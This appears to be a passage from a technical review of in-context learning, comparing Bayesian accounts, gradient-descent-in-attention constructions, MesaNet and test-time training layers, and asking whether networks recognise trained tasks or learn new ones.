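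Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on fourteen small tasks for which they could calculate the ideal solution. Ten tasks involved prediction, and four involved choosing between two slot machines. They trained ten LSTMs on each task, with episodes of 20 steps. They then compared the trained agents with the ideal ones, using forecasts for the prediction tasks and rewards for the slot machines. The two kinds of agent were almost indistinguishable, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

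Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories, using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second has a matching state in the first, so that both give the same outputs and move to matching states after the same input. They trained one network to translate the LSTM's memory into the ideal agent's counts, and another to translate the counts into the LSTM's memory. They then checked whether the translated states produced the right outputs.

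Translating the LSTM's state into the counts worked well, but translating the counts into the LSTM's state often didn't, probably because the LSTM stores more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states, in which case no translation can recover the state from the counts alone. Log loss doesn't penalise a network for keeping useless information, so the theory gives no reason to expect the most compact memory.

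Even a successful translation doesn't establish that a network uses the counts researchers can read from its memory. On the slot machines, the memories of untrained networks also matched the ideal agent's states closely. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to send every history to a different state, and a flexible translator can work out the counts from that state. The matching outputs are better evidence, because an untrained network doesn't produce them.

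Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, studied the order in which a network learns the parts of a task. In one experiment, the task was to learn a linear map from examples. Such a map splits into independent components of different strengths, and a network that learns a single map by gradient descent learns the strongest components first. Rabinowitz compared this network with an LSTM that had trained on many maps and then had to learn a new one with its weights frozen. Rabinowitz repeated the comparison with curves made by adding slow and fast waves, and with a game in which each of five contexts had its own correct action. The table shows how many times as long the harder part of each task took to learn as the easier part.

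| Harder part compared with easier part | Gradient descent on one task | Frozen network on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Component 50 times weaker | 9 | 1.05 |
| Fifth frequency, compared with the first | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Last context learned, compared with the first | about 400 | 4.3 |

The frozen networks learned nearly everything at once, and the Bayesian calculations that Rabinowitz ran for the two regression tasks showed the same pattern. The architecture doesn't explain this, because an LSTM trained on a single regression task learned in the usual staggered order. These results are good evidence that the inner process isn't a faster copy of the outer one, although it could still be some other form of gradient descent.

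Rabinowitz trained one network only on curves made of the third, fourth and fifth frequencies, and it then ignored slower waves completely. An ideal Bayesian would do the same, since no data can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. But the networks also failed to learn linear maps with unusually strong components, which an ideal Bayesian would soon have learned, because the prior gave such maps a small but positive probability and the examples contained very little noise. Rabinowitz suggests that the large outputs may have pushed the LSTM's units beyond their working range. The networks therefore resembled Bayesian inference only over the range where outer training had shaped them.

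### From coins to text

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that documents act as separate tasks in a language model's training, even though they aren't labelled that way. Each document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which the model must infer to predict the next words. Given a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", a model can infer that the concept links names to nationalities and continue with "Polish".

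Prompts don't look like training documents, which is a difficulty for the Bayesian account. A biography of Einstein would go on to his occupation, while a prompt might jump to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues modelled documents as coming from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving at random between unseen states. They proved that, with enough examples, prediction becomes optimal if each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples can take away.

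Suppose that two concepts start out equally likely and each example is twice as probable under the right one. After ten examples, the odds in favour of the right concept are 1,024 to 1. If each join divides these odds by 1.5, they still grow by a factor of 4/3 per example and reach about 18 to 1. If each join divides them by 3, the odds after ten examples favour the wrong concept by about 58 to 1.

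The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in the distribution. Xie and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on artificial text of this kind. Both improved when the prompt had more examples or longer ones, and this in-context learning depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. But larger models did better in context than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well. The theory doesn't explain this, because it treats all models that fit the training distribution as the same predictor.

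Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested real language models using a property that ideal forecasts must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a forecaster invents the next few observations according to its own probabilities and then forecasts again, the new forecast should on average equal the old one. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The coin predictor passes. It starts at 6/34 and imagines a 1 with that probability, which would raise its forecast to 7/35, or a 0 with probability 28/34, which would lower it to 6/35. The average is

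(6/34)(7/35) + (28/34)(6/35) = 6/34

A forecaster that fails this test changes its predictions without any new information. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it simulates more patients, the company's conclusion depends partly on how many it simulates.

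In the experiments, several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, continued lists of random observations. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coin biases. Failures became more common when the models generated 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the ideal in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

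Falck and colleagues also used a fair coin to test how uncertain the models were about its bias, which they measured by comparing many generated continuations. An ideal forecaster's uncertainty roughly halves when the number of observed tosses quadruples. The uncertainty of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 fell more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the ideal.

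Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The long continuations are the weakest evidence for this, since small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on short continuations.

A deeper problem is that the test assumes the forecaster is sure that order is irrelevant. A forecaster who suspected that the coin's odds were rising would expect more ones later, and would fail the test despite following Bayes' rule. Language models train on stories, tables and conversations, where order nearly always matters, so they may never become certain that a list of digits is random. The results therefore show that these models, all released by 2023, don't treat random data as an ideal statistician would,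 but the models could still be making Bayesian predictions with a broader and less suitable set of hypotheses.

### Recovering the prior from a network's own forecasts

A single forecast reveals little about the distribution behind it. Someone who is certain that the coin's bias is 6/34 gives the same forecast as someone with a Beta(6, 28) posterior. Their forecasts differ after the next toss. If it is a 1, the first person's forecast stays at 0.176 and the second's rises to 0.2.

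*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a more striking example with two priors. An unknown rule multiplies two inputs by two coefficients and adds the results, with a little noise. The only observation is that inputs of 1 and 1 gave 1, so the coefficients add up to about 1. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero spreads the posterior smoothly around coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. A "spike-and-slab" prior, under which some coefficients are likely to be exactly zero, favours rules in which only one input affects the output. For inputs of 1 and −1, the likeliest output is 0 under the first prior, but either clearly positive or clearly negative, with equal probability, under the second. The average is 0 in both cases, so a network that reports only the average as its best guess gives the same answer under either prior.

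In the earlier tests, Rabinowitz's regression networks gave only single guesses, so they could be shown to agree with Bayesian inference only on averages. Mikulik and colleagues compared whole forecast distributions in their prediction tasks, which is a stricter test but still compares only forecasts.

Aswadi and colleagues instead use predictive Monte Carlo. They trained a transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases, gave it 5 ones and 27 zeros, and let it generate a long continuation. The fraction of ones in the completed sequence is one sample of the coin's bias. Over many repetitions, the samples closely matched Beta(6, 28). A predictor certain that the bias was 0.176, the mean of that distribution, would have produced fractions all close to that value. When the prompt was empty, the samples were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as in the training prior.

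Aswadi and colleagues repeated the exercise with coloured balls drawn from urns, linear regression, and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. The training tasks for these experiments came from a small fixed set, which raises the separate question of whether a transformer has memorised those tasks or generalised beyond them. On familiar prompts, the recovered posteriors matched the exact ones, though less clearly for the Markov chains. On unfamiliar regression prompts, the recovered posteriors matched neither of the two calculated for comparison.

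Aswadi and colleagues can't say whether the transformer or the method causes the mismatch. The method is valid only if the transformer's own continuations eventually behave as if order didn't matter (or, for Markov chains, as if only the transitions between symbols mattered). Nobody has managed to verify this for a trained transformer. They also don't know whether the method works on large language models, and the drift Falck and colleagues found is a reason for caution.

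Predictive Monte Carlo uses only the transformer's outputs, so two networks with the same output probabilities would yield the same prior and posterior, even if their internal calculations had nothing in common. The method gives a much fuller description of the function a network computes, but no information about how the network computes it.

### One function, several procedures

Sceptics can use the theory to argue that there is no second learning algorithm. The best possible network computes P(x | h), which is a conditional probability, so they would say the network only conditions on its input.

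The premises are right. At the level of inputs and outputs, an ideal learner and an ideal conditioner are the same function, and no experiment that looks only at forecasts could tell them apart. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because many procedures compute that function. These four all forecast 6/34 after 5 ones and 27 zeros:

| Procedure | What it stores | What it does after a new toss |
|---|---|---|
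| Counting | The numbers of ones and zeros | Adds one to a count and takes the ratio |
| Error correction | The forecast p and the number of tosses n | Moves p towards the result by a fraction 1/(n + 3) of the error |
| Explicit Bayes | A probability for every possible bias | Multiplies each by its likelihood, rescales and averages |
| Rereading | The whole sequence | Counts everything again from the beginning |

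Error correction is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate that falls as tosses accumulate. If the next toss is a 1, the rule moves the forecast 1/35 of the way from 6/34 to 1, which gives exactly 0.2. This is both learning, as psychologists would call it, and inference, as statisticians would. All four procedures also meet Mitchell's definition of learning.

Saying that a network "only conditions" is also less informative than it sounds. As Aswadi and colleagues point out, any model that gives probabilities for the next symbol defines a unique distribution over whole sequences. Its outputs are that distribution's conditional probabilities, even if the model is an untrained network that produces nonsense. The Bayesian account is informative only when it specifies the hypotheses and the prior, as Ortega and colleagues do for the coin.

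A network can also match the ideal learner without containing anything worth calling a learning algorithm. For ten tosses, a table of 1,023 stored answers would be enough. Such a table is impossible for longer sequences, but ruling it out doesn't show which compact procedure the network uses instead.

Some recent theoretical work treats the two levels as competing explanations. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, study recurrent networks whose update depends on the current input, on tasks in which the hidden quantity keeps changing. They prove that these networks can represent the Kalman filter, the ideal method for tracking such a quantity when the task's parameters are known. They also prove that the networks' forecasts approach the ideal even when those parameters are unknown, provided that outer training reaches the best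 possible weights. They propose "optimal inference" as a replacement for the view that transformers perform gradient descent on their context.

However, the Kalman filter also corrects its estimate by a fraction of the latest error, so the same method can do both inference and error correction. Zhang and Xing show that their network can beat a method that wrongly treats related errors as independent. That gap comes from different assumptions about the data, and a gradient method with the right assumptions wouldn't have the same disadvantage.

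Which procedure a network uses matters most outside the training conditions, where the theory no longer determines its outputs. A network that keeps counts may fail when a total exceeds any it reached in training, and one that rereads its input may fail when the sequence no longer fits in its context. The procedure also matters for inner alignment. The log loss in the derivation is the outer training objective, and none of the four procedures in the table represents it or searches for forecasts that would lower it. A network could still reach the same forecasts by such a search, and its outputs on the training tasks wouldn't reveal the search.

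Researchers can distinguish some of these procedures by changing the network's activations. Suppose they change a stored count of ones from 5 to 10. A network that keeps a running count should then forecast 11/39, or about 0.28, and the error should affect its forecast for every later toss. A network that recounts from the beginning at each toss might give one wrong forecast but would recover at the next toss.

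## Gradient descent and other algorithms inside a forward pass

Researchers can edit a stored count only if they know which activations hold it. To meet the third criterion, an identifiable update rule, they must also show the arithmetic by which a network turns examples into a better prediction. Most of this work uses linear regression because researchers can compare the network with several exact methods for solving it. The boldest claim is that a forward pass, a single run from input to output with the weights frozen, can contain steps of gradient descent.

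### One attention layer and one gradient step

In linear regression, each example has an input x (a list of numbers) and a label y. The task is to find coefficients w that make w · x close to y. With N examples, the usual loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent moves w against the slope of this loss. Starting from w = 0, one step with step size η gives

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for a new input q is then

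w · q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · q)

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that an attention layer can make the same calculation. A standard attention layer scores how well the current item's query matches each key, then uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention skips softmax and multiplies each value by its raw score, so its output is Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · query). If each key is an example's input, each value is that example's label, and the query is the new input, then multiplying this sum by η/N gives exactly the gradient-descent prediction.

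With η = 1 and two examples, (1, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1) with label −1, one step of gradient descent moves the coefficients from zero to ½[2(1, 0) − 1(0, 1)] = (1, −0.5). For the query (1, 1), these coefficients predict 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The attention layer gives the same prediction without computing the coefficients. Both keys match the query with a score of 1, so the layer adds the values 2 and −1 and halves the sum to get 0.5.

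Coefficients of 2 and −1 would fit both examples and predict 1, so one step has covered half the distance. In the full construction, each layer also subtracts from each example's label the amount its step added to the prediction for that example, so the labels 2 and −1 become 1 and −0.5. A second layer applies the same calculation to these remainders and adds 0.25 to the prediction, bringing it to 0.75, the same as two steps of ordinary gradient descent. If the starting coefficients w₀ aren't zero, the layer uses the errors yᵢ − w₀ · xᵢ as its values instead of the labels. The step size and starting coefficients are part of the frozen weights, so outer training sets them.

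### What small networks learn to do

The construction proves that some setting of the weights performs a gradient step, but outer training might produce a different setting. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten coefficients, and compared it with a hand-built layer that used the best step size. The two layers made almost the same predictions and had the same loss. Their weights also matched after a simple rescaling, and a layer with the average of both sets of weights performed just as well.

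Two further tests used conditions absent from the layer's training. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and the hand-built one lost accuracy to the same extent. When the researchers applied each layer fifty times in a row, with slightly damped updates, the loss fell along the same curve for both. Outer training had not rewarded either of these similarities, so they are better evidence of a shared procedure than the matching predictions are.

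Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps and matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues named GD++, which also rescales the inputs at each step so that one step size suits every direction. But matching a five-layer network required tuning ten numbers, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights now increased the loss. The theory also fits standard attention less well, since a single softmax layer couldn't match even one gradient step.

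Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked which textbook method a standard transformer resembles. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients with the lowest total squared error, and the smallest such coefficients if several sets fit equally well. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ|w|², which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Its solution is

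w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs, one per row, y lists the labels, and I is the identity matrix.

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on contexts of 40 examples, with eight coefficients to find. A 16-layer network's predictions were close to those of ordinary least squares, and much further from those of nearest-neighbour methods or a single step of gradient descent. The comparison is most informative with fewer than eight examples, because many sets of coefficients then fit the data perfectly. If the only example is (1, 0) with label 2, for instance, coefficients of (2, 0), (2, 5) and (2, −1) all fit. Least squares gives (2, 0), the smallest coefficients that fit, and the network's predictions consistently matched this solution. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the network behaved like ridge regression with the penalty at which ridge regression gives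 the Bayesian prediction.

One-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. It is therefore misleading to speak of a single algorithm behind in-context learning, even on one kind of task.

Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small separate networks that learn to read a quantity from another network's activations. On a problem with four coefficients, the probes could recover the vector Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from around layer 12. The ridge formula also computes Xᵀy before the coefficients. The probes did significantly worse on a control transformer trained on a single fixed set of coefficients, which had nothing to work out from the context. The real network stored both quantities in a more complicated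 form than the hand-built constructions do.

### From regression to sequences

In those experiments, outer training consisted entirely of regression problems. Language models instead learn by predicting the next item of a sequence, without labelled examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) studied a setting closer to language modelling in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. In their simplest task, each item is a list of numbers, and an unknown matrix turns each item into the next, with a little noise. In two dimensions, the sequence could be a point that moves round a circle by the same unknown angle each time. The researchers drew a new matrix for every sequence, so the network couldn't memorise one.

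Each pair of neighbours, such as the first and second items, is an example of what the hidden matrix does. A transformer could therefore fit its own matrix Φ to the sequence by reducing

Σ ½ |sₜ₊₁ − Φ sₜ|²

where sₜ is the item at position t. It would first have to bring neighbouring items together, because it receives them one at a time. The trained networks did this in their first layer. A probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position.

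The evidence for the fitting step is strongest in simplified networks that receive neighbouring items already joined. A single linear attention layer learned to reproduce one gradient step on the squared error almost exactly. In six-layer networks, the researchers replaced the 3,200 weights of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) with a 16-number expression and lost almost no accuracy.

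For standard transformers, they relied on behaviour and probes. As sequences grew longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell in almost exactly the same way as those of three and seven steps, respectively, of a hand-built algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to resemble the transformer. Probes for the next item also became more accurate with each layer, as they should if each layer improves the fit.

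The best evidence for the proposed mechanism may be a mistake that the networks made. After the networks had been trained on sequences, the researchers gave them ordinary regression problems in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Joining every pair of neighbours is wrong here, because it treats x₂ as the consequence of y₁ when the two are unrelated. The networks' error rose at first and then fell. A conventional least-squares program that used the same overlapping pairs showed the same rise. The proposed mechanism explains this error, whereas a network that had simply recognised a regression problem would have no obvious reason to make it.

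Von Oswald and colleagues call the process mesa-optimization because outer training produced it and it lowers an objective inside the network. They say more work is needed outside their controlled setting. Whether an inner squared error of this kind is a concern for inner alignment is a separate question.

### Different algorithms with the same predictions

As with the coin forecasts, several regression methods can give the same answers. The one-step result is a clear example. Hebb's rule, an old model of learning in the brain, strengthens the link between an input and a label each time they occur together, regardless of the size of the error. Its update, w ← w + (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ, is identical to a gradient step on the squared error when w starts at 0. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) derive linear attention from this rule in *MesaNet*.

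In the worked example, the two rules separate only at the second step:

| Steps | Prediction by gradient descent on the squared error | Prediction by Hebb's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.5 |

Gradient descent slows down as it approaches the correct answer, 1, while Hebb's rule passes 1 and keeps going. Their first steps from zero are the same, so a single layer that starts there can't show whether the network is reducing a squared error. The 2022 paper similarly concedes that the same layer can be interpreted as taking a weighted average of the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues reply that deeper networks correct the labels repeatedly, which a single round of averaging can't do. The matches with GD++ support this reply, because GD++ corrects what remains of each label.

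Deeper networks raise another ambiguity, because gradient descent from zero reaches the least-squares solution if it runs for long enough, and the textbook formula gives the same solution directly. The 16-layer network's agreement with least squares is therefore compatible with both methods. The probes don't fully distinguish them either. The ridge formula uses Xᵀy, but the first gradient step from zero is also a multiple of Xᵀy, and any successful method must end up with something equivalent to the coefficients.

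In the 2023 paper's multi-layer algorithm, most layers approximate the latest item multiplied by an inverse matrix, and one gradient step then completes the calculation. We could equally call this an iterative way to evaluate the ridge formula. There is strong evidence that these small networks perform regression on their context, but "gradient descent" exactly describes only the simplest of them.

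### Order effects in a language model

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to drawing conclusions about language models from these experiments. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The constructions prove the first claim. Training on regression problems shows that outer training can find such weights when the tasks reward them, but this is little evidence about a model trained on books and web pages.

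One of their arguments is that LLaMA-7B, an early language model with seven billion weights, has far fewer weights near zero than the 2022 construction would require. In that construction, the keys and queries copy the input, so nearly all the weights that compute them are zero. In a model of LLaMA-7B's size, the proportion would exceed 99.99%. But the construction isn't unique, since only certain products of the weight matrices affect the result. Rotating the coordinates in which the network represents its inputs would make most of the zeros nonzero without changing the calculation. The argument therefore rules out only that particular set of weights, and the model could still implement the algorithm with others.

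Shen and colleagues' main experiment tested whether the order of examples matters. Full gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so shuffling them changes nothing. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight news items with their topics, in ten different orders, and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied considerably, and more than when the researchers trained the model's weights on the same examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two common methods whose results can depend on order.

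This is strong evidence against an exact equivalence with full gradient descent, but weaker evidence against gradient-like steps inside the network. Language models process text from left to right, so each example can draw only on those before it, and a stack of gradient-step layers would also be sensitive to order. Suppose two examples have the same input, 1, but different labels, 2 and −1, and the query is also 1. Two steps of full gradient descent with η = 1 predict 0.5 in either order. Two left-to-right attention layers built as before predict 0.25 if the label 2 comes first and 1 if it comes second. The 2023 paper also notes that stacking its one-step layers in a left-to-right network gives a biased algorithm.

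Shen and colleagues also compared the model's ten most probable next words after it had read some examples with its ten most probable after it had trained on them. The two lists overlapped less than those from two different orderings of the same prompt. But most lists also overlapped little when the researchers compared models trained with different learning rates and for different lengths of time. Low overlap therefore doesn't show on its own that learning from examples in the prompt differs from gradient descent.

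Shen and colleagues' test of an inner model was also limited, because if a transformer trains a small model within itself, nobody knows in advance which weights correspond to that model. They tried the value weights of one middle layer and one deep layer, and acknowledge that an exhaustive search wasn't feasible. They concede that the hypothesis of an equivalence for any pretrained model and any task may be too strong.

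Their results refute that universal claim. Some language models may still use gradient-like updates on some tasks, but the regression experiments don't establish that they do. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised in 2022 that language models use similar mechanisms, but expected their own findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Whether location can decide the matter

A simpler criterion would be to look at where the change happens. On this view, a system learns if its weights change and merely responds if only its activations change. Linear attention creates a difficulty for the distinction, because there are two ways to calculate its output:

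Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values. A program that follows the left side keeps a list of examples and goes through it for every query. One that follows the right side keeps a single matrix and adds to it as each example arrives. In the worked example, with the factor of ½ included, this matrix is (1, −0.5), the same coefficients that gradient descent found. The first program appears to look up stored examples and the second to train a small linear model, but both predict 0.5, so engineers can choose whichever is faster.

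*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, a 2024 paper on layers that train themselves during use, defines a learner broadly as anything with an internal store, an operation that trains on new data, and an operation that predicts. The store may hold the weights of a small model, which gradient steps update. It may also hold a plain list of past data, in which case training means adding to the list.

Dherin and colleagues extend the argument with their identity, which rewrites the effect of context on a transformer block as a small change to one layer's weights. This change grows with each token (a word or piece of a word) added to the context, giving a sequence of weights W₀, W₁, W₂, …. They show that each move in the sequence has the form of a gradient step on some loss. They also checked the identity numerically in a ten-layer transformer, where the outputs of the two calculations agreed to about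 one part in a million.

This does not prove that transformers learn by gradient descent, because, as the 2026 revision of the paper points out, any sequence of changes can take this form. Suppose that a number goes from 1 to 5 and then to 2, for no reason. Define the first loss as −4w and the second as 3w. Their slopes are −4 and 3, so gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves the number up by 4 and then down by 3. Because the losses were defined from the changes, they can't explain them.

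The identity also holds for untrained networks with random weights, and for prompts that contain no examples of any task. An untrained network matches the "gradient steps" as closely as a trained one, even though it gets no better at anything. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never computes it. We therefore can't use the identity to determine whether a network learns, or which procedure it runs.

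Evidence about learning must come from the specific changes a trained network makes. Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit updates of a transformer trained on linear regression with explicit training of the same layer's weights on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and their updates pointed in similar directions. They also proved that, for linear attention with suitable weights, the implicit update is a real gradient step on the squared error, as in the 2022 construction. Both results involve a meaningful loss, which the general identity doesn't supply.

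They also tried to move the information from activations into weights. The exact correction differs for each query, so they fitted a single correction to as many as 100 queries at once. On regression tasks, this fixed weight change nearly reproduced the effect of the context, even for new queries. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) describes similar systems for language models, which train temporary extra weights on a text so that they can then discard the text.

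Where a system stores information still has practical consequences. Activations normally disappear when the context is cleared, while changed weights remain until someone restores them. *Latent Context Compilation* warns that writing a particular text into the weights often makes a model forget how to follow instructions in general, and that switching between texts takes substantial resources. These are good reasons to record where the information is stored, but the location doesn't show whether the system is learning, since the same regression procedure can use either kind of storage.

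### Optimizers built in by design

Networks with test-time training layers certainly contain an inner learning procedure. A test-time training layer uses the weights of a small model as its hidden state and updates them with a gradient step for each new item. As *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) explains, the layer trains a different sequence of these inner weights for every input sequence. The outer weights, including those that define the inner training task, can stay frozen.

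Some versions train on the context more directly. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a language model keeps updating its own weights during use by predicting the next token of the text it is reading. The inner loss is therefore the same kind of loss that trained the model. Outer training includes these updates on each training sequence, so that the model starts from weights that are easy to improve.

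MesaNet shows what a built-in optimizer looks like when it solves its problem completely. For every token, each of its main layers finds the matrix Φ that best maps all the keys so far to their values. It minimises

½ Σ ζᵢ |vᵢ − Φ kᵢ|² + a penalty on large entries of Φ

where the factors ζᵢ reduce the influence of old items. The layer doesn't have to store every key and value, because the solution depends only on two running totals, G = Σ ζᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ and H = Σ ζᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ. Its output for a query q is G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where Λ sets the strength of the penalty.

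In the worked example, with no forgetting, G is (2, −1) and H is the identity matrix. If the penalty is negligible, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, which is the correct answer, whereas one gradient step got only halfway there. If Λ is 0.1 times the identity matrix, the output is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The layer finds the solution with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative way to solve systems of linear equations. With no iterations, the layer reduces to ordinary linear attention with forgetting.

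Von Oswald and colleagues trained versions of MesaNet with up to a billion weights on ordinary text. On average, the largest predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size, doing better early in a passage and worse later. On tests of recalling facts from the context, the transformer scored 52% and MesaNet 42%. On word-scrambling puzzles with 100 worked examples in the prompt, MesaNet scored 10% and the transformer 7%. A model with an inner optimizer can therefore be a competent language model, though the optimizer has no general advantage over attention.

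The designers know where the optimizer is, so they can interfere with it. They trained the network with 30 solver iterations per token and then reduced the number. Predictions got worse, especially late in a passage, where the inner problems tend to be harder. When each layer could stop once its answer was accurate enough, the average fell to about nine iterations with no loss of performance. To run a similar experiment on an ordinary transformer, researchers would first have to find the part that carries out the iterations.

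MesaNet clearly meets the criterion of an identifiable update rule, but it isn't evidence that outer training produces optimizers by itself, because engineers wrote the solver. Outer training determines the keys and values, and therefore which regression problems the layer will solve. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same point when they connect their work to mesa-optimization, saying that training produces the objectives but not the optimizers. In the 2023 experiments on standard transformers, training had to produce both.

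Many researchers describe one family of test-time training layers as memorising a map from keys to values while the network runs. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports several kinds of behaviour that contradict this description. The paper shows that a broad class of such layers can be rewritten as a learned form of linear attention, and uses this result to simplify the layers and run them faster. The layers still take gradient steps, since a gradient step and linear attention can be the same calculation. But the result means that reading an update rule in a network's code may not reveal what the updates contribute to its predictions.

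## Recognising a trained task versus learning a new one

An update rule inside a network may work only on the tasks that outer training used. To meet the fourth criterion, a network must also get better at tasks unlike those in training. The weather forecasters that the alignment researcher Abram Demski introduced in the 2020 dispute range from less to more general. The simplest needs only one fixed pattern. The most general faces patterns that change over time. Rain may alternate with sun for a while, for example, and then settle into a cycle of two wet days and one dry one. Demski suggested that at some point it may be easier for training to produce one general way of adapting than a separate response to every pattern.

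Demski wanted to count only that general way of adapting as a second learner, and to call everything below it a very good conditional model. Such a model does task recognition, which means using the context to identify which already known task it faces. Task learning means using the context to work out a rule that outer training did not store. If a language model does sums better after reading three worked examples, it has probably recognised that the text consists of sums rather than learned addition. Demski admitted that many cases are harder to place. A model that writes a parody in an unfamiliar style after one short sample draws heavily on what it already knows, yet the task is new.

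Shah doubted that there was a sharp line and expected a continuum, asking whether even human reasoning would count as general-purpose. Shah had heard, but not checked, that neural networks can quickly overtake human understanding in areas that people never evolved to handle, such as DNA. If so, perhaps gradient descent is the real general-purpose learner and human reasoning is a very good conditional model.

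Researchers could not tell whether GPT-3 was recognising a trained task or learning a new one, because nobody had a list of the tasks in its training data. Others have since trained small networks on tasks they chose themselves, so they know which tasks are new to the network.

### Sixty heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose outer training uses only two coins, equally often: one lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The frozen network then receives 100 tosses of some coin, of which 60 are heads.

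A memorising predictor assigns probability only to the two coins from training. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The 20 extra heads give odds of 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one, so it forecasts 0.8 for the next toss. A generalising predictor that starts with every bias equally likely forecasts 61/102, or about 0.6.

If the coin's true bias is 0.6, the memorising predictor has an expected log loss of 0.78 per toss. A forecaster that ignored the tosses and always predicted 0.5 would have a lower loss, 0.69. More data doesn't help, because it only raises the odds in favour of the wrong coin.

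On the training coins, however, the memorising predictor is better. After four heads in five tosses of the 0.8 coin, it forecasts 0.79, while the generalising predictor forecasts 5/7, or 0.71. Outer training therefore rewards recognition. Both predictors improve with frozen weights and follow Bayes' rule, so the first two criteria don't distinguish between them.

Testing on an unfamiliar coin can distinguish a predictor that memorised the training coins from one that learns a new coin's bias, but only if the coin is different enough from the training coins. Suppose training used ten coins with biases of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the memorising predictor would put nearly all its probability on the coins at 0.55 and 0.65, about half on each, and so forecast about 0.6, as the learning predictor would. Good performance on a new task is therefore weak evidence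 of task learning when there are many training tasks.

### Training on a known list of tasks

Kirsch and colleagues call a learning algorithm general-purpose if it works on a wide range of tasks. To get enough tasks for training, they altered MNIST, a collection of labelled handwritten digits. Each task combined a random linear map, which scrambled the pixels, with a shuffle of the ten labels. A transformer received labelled examples from one task and had to label the next image.

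Kirsch and colleagues measured how much the network's accuracy rose between the first image and the last. When they trained it on few tasks, accuracy didn't rise, because the network had memorised every task and did well from the first image. With more training tasks, accuracy rose, but only on those tasks. With at least 8,192 training tasks, it also rose on new scramblings, and even on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data in any form.

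After training on digits and then reading 99 labelled pictures of clothing, the frozen transformer labelled the next picture correctly 62% of the time. A network that instead updated its weights by gradient descent after each example reached 51%, and guessing would give 10%. On small colour photographs, the two networks reached only 19% and 15%. The clothing result is good evidence of task learning, because shirts and shoes look very different from digits. But every task had inputs of the same size and ten possible labels, which the researchers list among their method's limitations.

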